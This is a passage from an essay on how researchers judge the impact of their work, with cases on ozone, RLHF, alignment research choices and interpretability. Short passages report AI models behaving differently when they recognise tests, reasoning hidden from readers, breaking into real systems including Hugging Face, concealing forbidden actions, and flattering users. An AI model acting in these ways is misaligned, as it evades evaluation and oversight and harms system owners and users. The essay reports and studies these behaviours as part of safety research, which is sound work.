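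Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland and Molina called for a ban on releasing CFCs, and Rowland spent years arguing for it in public against manufacturers who said the theory was unproven.

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences largely supported Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland's argument that CFCs destroy ozone, and two years later the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling dramatically every spring. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and later amendments phased it out. A NASA-led team calculated in 2009 that without such controls, about two thirds of the world's ozone would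 have disappeared by 2065.

Historians can trace the paper's influence on the treaty because its claim was specific. Rowland and Molina named the substances responsible and the reactions involved, so other scientists could look for chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere, and they found it. The treaty then limited the same substances. Governments and scientific bodies also left public records of their reasons, while nobody has a comparable record of what Reagan or Gorbachev thought about nuclear winter. The problem was also easier to act on than most, since a fairly small number of companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes.

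Even when a result clearly led to a treaty, the treaty may not have depended on the people who found the result first. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone while studying rockets and volcanoes, and James Lovelock had already measured CFCs in the air. Somebody would probably have combined these findings within a few years and concluded that CFCs could destroy ozone. Farman's team would have found the ozone hole anyway, because the British had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s.

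Rowland and Molina gave scientists and governments a head start. When the ozone hole appeared, scientists already had a likely cause and a decade of research to build on, and diplomats were already negotiating. Without that, governments might have needed several more years to find the cause and agree on what to do. Such a delay would have mattered more than in many other fields because common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so those produced in each extra year would have kept destroying ozone long afterwards. As with other speed-up estimates, nobody can say exactly how many years they saved. But even two or three would make this a strong case of researchers correctly believing that their work could prevent a disaster.

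### When the sign is in dispute

Paul Christiano worked on AI alignment at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. He hoped it would be a first step towards supervising more capable systems. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Within two months, by one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, and Microsoft and Google were competing to build similar products.

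Some people who worried about AI thought that Christiano had helped to bring the danger closer. In 2023 he defended the work, arguing that researchers can't easily study the harder problems of alignment until someone has built the simple solutions and seen how they fail. He accepted that the method made AI more useful and therefore sped up progress, but he thought the effect was small and that other people would have developed the method anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten, and that it had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

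Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that human feedback was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released two years earlier. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as an extra $10 billion of investment.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that they would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released its next major model. He also objected that if Habryka gave every important cause of the AI boom this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the boom itself. Co-authors' claims of credit for a joint paper can also add up to more than the whole paper.

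Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than they first seemed to. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including large companies' internal spending, and put the total at $200–500 billion for 2023. That made ChatGPT's effect an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano said he would probably agree with. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards building powerful AI than most investment did, and that a race between Microsoft and Google would make regulation harder.

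They also disagreed about whether anyone else would have done the work. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would have used this method or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if Christiano had argued that the method would speed up AI. Habryka said a team that had developed the method without any connection to Christiano would be better evidence. This is a sensible test, similar to asking whether anyone else was close to Shannon's discovery. But it was hard to apply by 2023, because Christiano and his colleagues had already published their results and almost any later team could have learned from them.

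Replaceability reduces the work's benefit and harm together, so it can't settle whether the work did good. If someone else would have developed the method a year later, Christiano gave alignment researchers an extra year to study it and companies an extra year to profit from it. One critic argued that the work had no effect either way if others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner. Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, defenders of the work had often said it probably wouldn't happen without them. They had thought it safe because they didn't expect it to make AI much more useful commercially.

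Christiano himself made what may be the most damaging point against the work on human feedback. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start giving interesting results with fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had thought. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop human feedback and worked in the meantime on ideas that didn't need such large models. He still thought the work had been worth doing.

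Later events haven't settled the argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason well from automatic checks of its answers to mathematics and coding problems, with no human ratings in that part of its training. This suggests that some later progress didn't depend on human feedback, though it used related techniques. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Christiano could argue that developers learned about this failure because they had built the method, while a critic could reply that the method had exposed hundreds of millions of people to it.

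If Christiano's lower estimates are right, his work was good on balance even if it benefited alignment research only modestly, but the benefit would have to be much larger if Habryka's estimates are right. Neither could measure that benefit, so two well-informed people could agree on most of the events and still disagree about whether the world would have been safer if Christiano had done something else.

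### The people nobody wrote about

These cases show that one person, or a few, can sometimes affect a catastrophic risk, but not how often this happens. Ord says that his list of influential people in the history of the atomic bomb is biased towards those who turned out to have large effects, so it doesn't directly reflect how much influence a dedicated person could expect to have.

Suppose 20 people try to prevent catastrophes and half succeed, or 1,000 try and 1% succeed. In both cases, a historian who looks for successes will find ten. The two sets of biographies might be equally inspiring, but a researcher who followed their example would have a 50% chance of success in the first case and 1% in the second.

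Even the recorded failures mostly belong to people who became known for something else. Historians study Szilard's patent because he later worked on the bomb. About 70 scientists signed his petition of July 1945, which asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender, but it never reached Truman. Hardly anyone would have looked for an equally useless patent or unsuccessful petition by a less famous physicist.

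One remedy is to collect cases before knowing how they turned out. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, has started a list of early efforts, such as Szilard's patent, to address new risks. So far it has mainly checked whether each case belongs on the list and left the question of success for later. This is the right order, but the list can include only efforts that somebody recorded.

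Some successes are missing from the records too. The Soviet Union kept the false alarm secret, and Petrov became known only in the 1990s, after one of his former commanders described it in his memoirs. Other officers may remain unknown because their commanders never wrote memoirs. Failures are still more likely to be missing, because most go unrecorded even when nobody keeps them secret. A researcher who spends five years on an idea that leads nowhere usually moves on to another problem without publishing anything about the first.

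## Researchers' own accounts of choosing and quitting problems

Some researchers write publicly about problems they gave up on, or problems they think their colleagues avoid. These accounts contain reasoning that publication records and survey answers leave out. But a researcher who quietly changes topic after a bad year has less reason to write such an account than one with an argument to make. Researchers also explain their choices after making them, and by then better-sounding reasons may have replaced the ones that counted at the time.

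### How a field might drift towards easy problems

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most people in AI safety work on problems they chose because the problems are easy. He attributes this to selection and to researchers flinching away from harder problems.

To explain selection, he imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate between AI systems. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she isn't making progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see that he is producing something, though it is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity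 safer.

Different quitting rates could reshape a field quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year half of those on the hard problem leave it, compared with a tenth of those on the easy one. After five years, about 30 people would still be working on the easy problem and one or two on the hard one. About 95% of the remaining researchers would be on the easy problem, even though nobody had changed their mind about which problem matters more.

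Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is incompatible with racing. The other's views can be made to fit with racing if read loosely, so the company adopts them as its official position.

Flinching happens much faster. Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge, and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would keep researchers from finding out whether their fixes worked. She briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by assuming the difficulty away, calling the easier version useful marginal progress, or hoping that near-term AI systems will solve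 the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether the easier work helps, because the people around her act as if it does.

Alice, Bob and Carol have different problems with felt efficacy. Alice's low opinion of her own progress is accurate. Bob is right that he can do the work, but he treats this as evidence that the work will reduce the danger. Before trying something, Carol decides that she can't do it. A longer grant might keep Alice on the hard problem, but it wouldn't help Carol.

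Wentworth would rather recruit people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc because, in his experience, they see ways to approach the hard problems and typical science undergraduates don't. He would also keep them mostly apart from the existing field. His main example of such people is the attendees of a conference on alignment theory. But they had already chosen to work on such problems, so they aren't evidence of how many other physicists would avoid them.

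Wentworth also doesn't measure the drift. He mostly assumes it, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. The AE Studio survey is consistent with his account but didn't cover why respondents preferred approaches with tangible results. Flinching is especially hard to test. Wentworth says that someone who flinches will always find another rationalisation, but a researcher with a good reason for working on an easier problem would also give a reason when asked. He acknowledges that, under the selection model, the easy things could be the right ones to work on.

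### Replies from people who prefer experiments

Some critics take almost the opposite view of the field's history. Early alignment theory relied on analogies with evolution and on simplifying assumptions, such as an AI system with unlimited computing power. Neural networks then succeeded at task after task, and they were finite objects that researchers could inspect and alter. On this account, researchers moved to experiments because experiments had started to provide information about the systems people were actually building.

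Theory also attracts people for reasons unrelated to its importance. One critic of Wentworth's essay points out that speculating about idealised agents is fun, especially for newcomers, while running an experiment involves a lot of drudgery. People who have spent years on a theory also have a reason not to conclude that it was irrelevant. A theorist can therefore feel effective because her ideas are elegant, just as Bob feels effective because he has results. She may also take longer to discover a mistake, since she encounters less evidence that could contradict her.

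Another critic draws a comparison with language research, where many experts dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of meaning. Many academics took little interest in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that now looks like a step towards today's systems. Work that seems superficial can therefore lead to progress on the central problem, though such examples are easier to pick out afterwards than at the time.

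Wentworth accepted that progress on a hard problem needn't look like a direct attack on it. He judged a piece of work by whether it would still be relevant once someone had solved the rest of the problem. He thought interpretability did fairly well by this standard, and that it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

Even Alice's decision is open to dispute. One alignment researcher objected that the theoretical arguments against debate and eliciting latent knowledge don't rule out a messy combination of partial solutions, and that people often give up on a method at the first apparent obstacle. If that's right, Alice left too soon, and Bob may have been making real progress.

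### Two interpretability teams change course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues explained in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into components meant to be interpretable. They judged progress mainly by how accurately a small number of components could reconstruct the original activity. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the technique became useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

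The team learned more when it tried using sparse autoencoders for specific tasks. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built with them would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. But sparse autoencoders were good at finding things inside a model that nobody had thought to look for. Much like Bob, Nanda had been getting a steady supply of results that meant little, so he and Wentworth agree that researchers can easily feel they are making progress when they aren't.

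They disagree about the solution. The Google DeepMind team recommends choosing a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then finding a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy task would change the researchers' minds about how close they are to the goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but only for a limited period, ideally two weeks. After that, they look for a proxy task and usually move on if they can't find one.

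Their favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found the direction in the model's internal activity that separated a prompt about being tested from one about ordinary use, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. This simple method worked better than sparse autoencoders and required only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

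In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda said the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. He had once seen the field as a small chance of something enormous, but now saw it as a good chance of something moderately important. This change can look like difference-making risk aversion. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of achieving 100 units and a 40% chance of achieving 5 are both worth 2 units on average, but under the square-root measure the surer option is worth more than four times as much. Nanda's team, however, argues that the next researcher who joins will do more good by taking the pragmatic approach, which is a claim about expected value rather than a preference for safer bets.

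The team's researchers concede that they might be trading breakthroughs for quick wins, and say they disagree among themselves about how much undirected science the field needs. One commenter on their post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. How serious the trade-off is depends on how early a good idea shows promise. The table compares a researcher who spends two weeks on each direction with one who spends six months on each. Its assumptions are invented: a tenth of directions are good, and six months is always enough to recognise one.

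| | Two weeks each | Six months each |
|---|---|---|
| Directions tried in a year | 26 | 2 |
| Good directions among them | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Recognised, if half of good directions show promise in two weeks | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Recognised, if one in twenty does | 0.13 | 0.2 |

Ignoring follow-up time, short trials find more good directions as long as each has at least an 8% chance of showing promise within two weeks. But they mostly miss slow ideas, and if everyone in a field used them, researchers would hardly ever find out what they were missing. The team responds that two weeks is a time to check in, and that people may decide to continue. It also recommends longer periods for subjects such as new model architectures, where results take longer.

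A proxy can also stop tracking the goal. The team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that openly admit to lying, yet miss strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility* broadly supports the team's change of direction but sees this risk in the whole framework. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

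Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change for partly different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, but now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He stresses that the need has grown, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

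Nanda's team had concluded that the old goal was less tractable than it had hoped, while Lindsey's reasons are mostly about new problems becoming urgent. These two kinds of reasons would change different scores in the 80,000 Hours framework. Outsiders can also check more easily that the need has grown, because the incidents happened regardless of how effective interpretability researchers felt.

Wentworth and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also make opposite claims about the same field. Wentworth thinks people drift towards work with easy, visible results. Nanda's team expects curiosity-driven science to be over-represented, because many researchers find it the most appealing. Neither has counted how many researchers do each kind of work, and Nanda's team admits it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

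### Telling sound judgement from bias

Carol and Nanda could both say that they dropped a hard problem because they saw no way to make progress, but what they did beforehand is more informative. Carol looked for a way forward for a few seconds, while Nanda's team worked on sparse autoencoders for months, made predictions that could fail, and changed its plans when some of them failed. The team also gave up something it had put a lot of work into, which people rarely do just to feel better about their past work. But its new projects give quicker rewards, so its motives may still have been mixed.

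A researcher can check her reasons for leaving a problem by asking whether she would like someone else to work on it. If she thinks she lacks the skills, she should be glad to see a more suitable person try, and might even recommend funding the work. If she thinks nobody can make progress yet, she should be able to say what would have to change, such as a new instrument or a more capable model. The Google DeepMind team does this for some topics. For example, it considers detecting deception in models that reason without words extremely important, but wants to wait until it is clearer what such models will look like.

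The biologist could do the same with weapons inspection. She scored its solvability at 0 when she felt hopeless and had spent no time on it. She could spend two weeks looking for one sign of secret production that an inspector could measure from outside a building, and decide beforehand what she would count as promising. Finding nothing wouldn't prove much about the problem, but she would then be basing her low score on having tried it, not just on feeling hopeless.

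### Giving up on being the one

In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) describes deciding at 19 to save the world from superintelligent AI and deciding 25 years later to stop. He worked on the problem on nights and weekends while holding jobs at startups, then wrote a book of philosophy that he hoped would help others work on AI safety. By November 2026 he thought the most promising work was in policy and politics, which he had long avoided. He still calls his representatives and speaks up online, and he still believes that people can prevent a catastrophe, but he has given up on doing it by himself.

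He argues that many people working together usually save the world, as they did when they protected the ozone layer. In psychologists' terms, he still believes the remedy works but now thinks his own part in it is smaller. This view is probably more accurate than what he believed at 19. It needn't reduce his estimate of his expected effect, because a person can add a little to a large effort without deciding the outcome.

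Worley's essay also shows why such accounts are hard to use as evidence about researchers' belief in their own impact. He mentions a concussion with months of symptoms, a bigger role at work and a long-standing preference for philosophy over engineering. Any of these could have led him to stop. Moving into politics would also have been a large change of topic, and such changes usually reduce a researcher's impact. His belief that one person can't save the world may have caused his decision, or it may have made the decision easier to accept.

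In *I won't be able to avert catastrophe*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) feels like a man in a boat pushing a huge tanker with a stick. nonplus thinks it overwhelmingly likely that they won't be decisive, and rejects the idea that one person is responsible for making things go well. The essay moves through helplessness, anger, desperation, grief and gratitude, and ends with nonplus determined to make a serious effort anyway.

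Almost everyone who works on a global risk should agree that they are very unlikely to be decisive. But nonplus also writes of not making any difference at all, which doesn't follow from being unlikely to be decisive. In the earlier example of a field of 1,000 researchers, one more researcher saved thousands of lives in expectation by cutting the risk by 2.2 in a million, though a reduction that small probably feels much the same as none.

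Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Worley's essay, suggests a way to continue even when the feeling has gone. He reasons that if nothing he can do matters, giving up doesn't matter either, so he may as well keep taking steps in the right direction without expecting an effect. This works best when the steps take little time or effort. Someone who could spend the time with their children has a reason to stop that Nesov doesn't address, and he distinguishes working full time from doing something persistently in the background.

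### Despair as evidence about a problem

People in alignment circles often say that research feels hopeless until shortly before it succeeds. Wilbur Wright is said to have thought that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. If researchers feel equally stuck whether a solution is two or fifty years away, they can't use that feeling to judge how close they are, even though they work on the problem every day and know its difficulties better than anyone.

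A year without progress is usually only weak evidence that a problem can't be solved with current knowledge. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that it can be, and that if so, she has a 10% chance of making visible progress in a year. After a year with none, she should lower her estimate to about 47%. If ten people tried independently and all failed, it should fall to 26%. But researchers who share offices and forums affect each other's moods, so ten discouraged colleagues may be much weaker evidence than ten independent failures.

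Nick Cammarata, a pioneer of interpretability, said he had left his earlier work in the field pessimistic about its future, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. In October 2026 he published an essay arguing that neural networks may be far easier to understand than people had assumed. One neuron in an image model had puzzled researchers because it responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy things, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

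Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that this will give a complete picture, because a neuron that makes sense alone could still do something harmful in combination with others. It is also unclear whether the method will work on the far larger models companies use today.

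Cammarata may be too hopeful now, just as he may have been too pessimistic before, but his earlier despair seems to have reflected the tools he had more than any limit on what people could learn. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes similar swings across the field, with high spirits after a breakthrough in 2023, confusion and misery by 2024–2025, and excitement again more recently. Researchers' hopes rose and fell with their latest technique, so their enthusiasm deserves about as much suspicion as their gloom. People also tell the stories of Wright and Cammarata because a surprise followed the pessimism, so such stories leave out researchers who gave up on a problem in despair and were right.

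### Leaving an AI company and staying in one

Feeling ineffective can lead people inside AI companies to resign. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake.

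Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. In his resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translates into Croatian, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are trapped in a race. He said they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves despite the risk.

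Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports the researcher's view that companies shouldn't keep accelerating just because competitors will. The argument he rejected relies on replaceability. Ten people who each release a copy of a harmful model could make the same excuse, that the others would have released it anyway.

Coxon wrote more about what the companies could change than about his own influence. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down together, because incidents such as OpenAI's models breaking into the AI company Hugging Face had made agreement more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

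Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention a few days earlier, and like Hubinger, he stayed in his job.

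Fear of the danger therefore can't explain who left. Beliefs about their own impact might, but their jobs also differed. Coxon helped to build more capable models, so his work may well have increased the risk, if it had any effect on it. Hubinger's job is to make models safer, and he could reasonably think that an unsolved problem is a reason to keep working on it. Coxon's pretraining research would also be easier to replace than the public effect of his resignation, which prompted a senior colleague to say openly that there was no plan.

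People who stay can point to changes inside their companies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Staff may have argued for it in private, and public pressure or the prospect of regulation may also have contributed. An employee who had pushed for such a change for months would naturally feel she had helped cause it, and one who had resigned to demand it might feel the same.

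### An answer to feeling powerless

Coxon and Pachocki both wanted coordination that no single employee could bring about. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that the public could bring it about. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but most of them don't yet treat it as a top priority. If they did, he thinks the US government would have little difficulty stopping a race to superintelligence, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the necessary computers are in enormous buildings at known locations. He accepts that each person has a modest effect but expects the combined effect to be enormous, probably larger than that of the AI companies.

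Wiblin's article addresses all three beliefs that make up felt efficacy. He explains how public concern could reduce the danger, and suggests actions nearly anyone can take, such as talking to friends or visiting an elected representative. He also tells readers that a broad movement won't happen without "you and people like you". That phrase conflates the group with the individual, since the movement does need people like the reader but losing one of them would hardly affect it.

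One person's contribution could still be worthwhile. If ten million people spoke up and together cut the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 1 percentage point, the average contribution would be a one-in-a-billion reduction, or eight lives saved in expectation. That is more than an average British doctor saves over a career, and it would take only a few evenings. Both the ten million and the percentage point are invented, and someone who joined late might contribute much less.

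Wiblin wrote mainly for people who can't change jobs, so his advice doesn't tell a researcher which problem to study. It may still help a researcher who feels as nonplus does. She can write to a representative in an hour without having to believe that she will be decisive, and without abandoning a hard research problem for one that makes her feel more useful.
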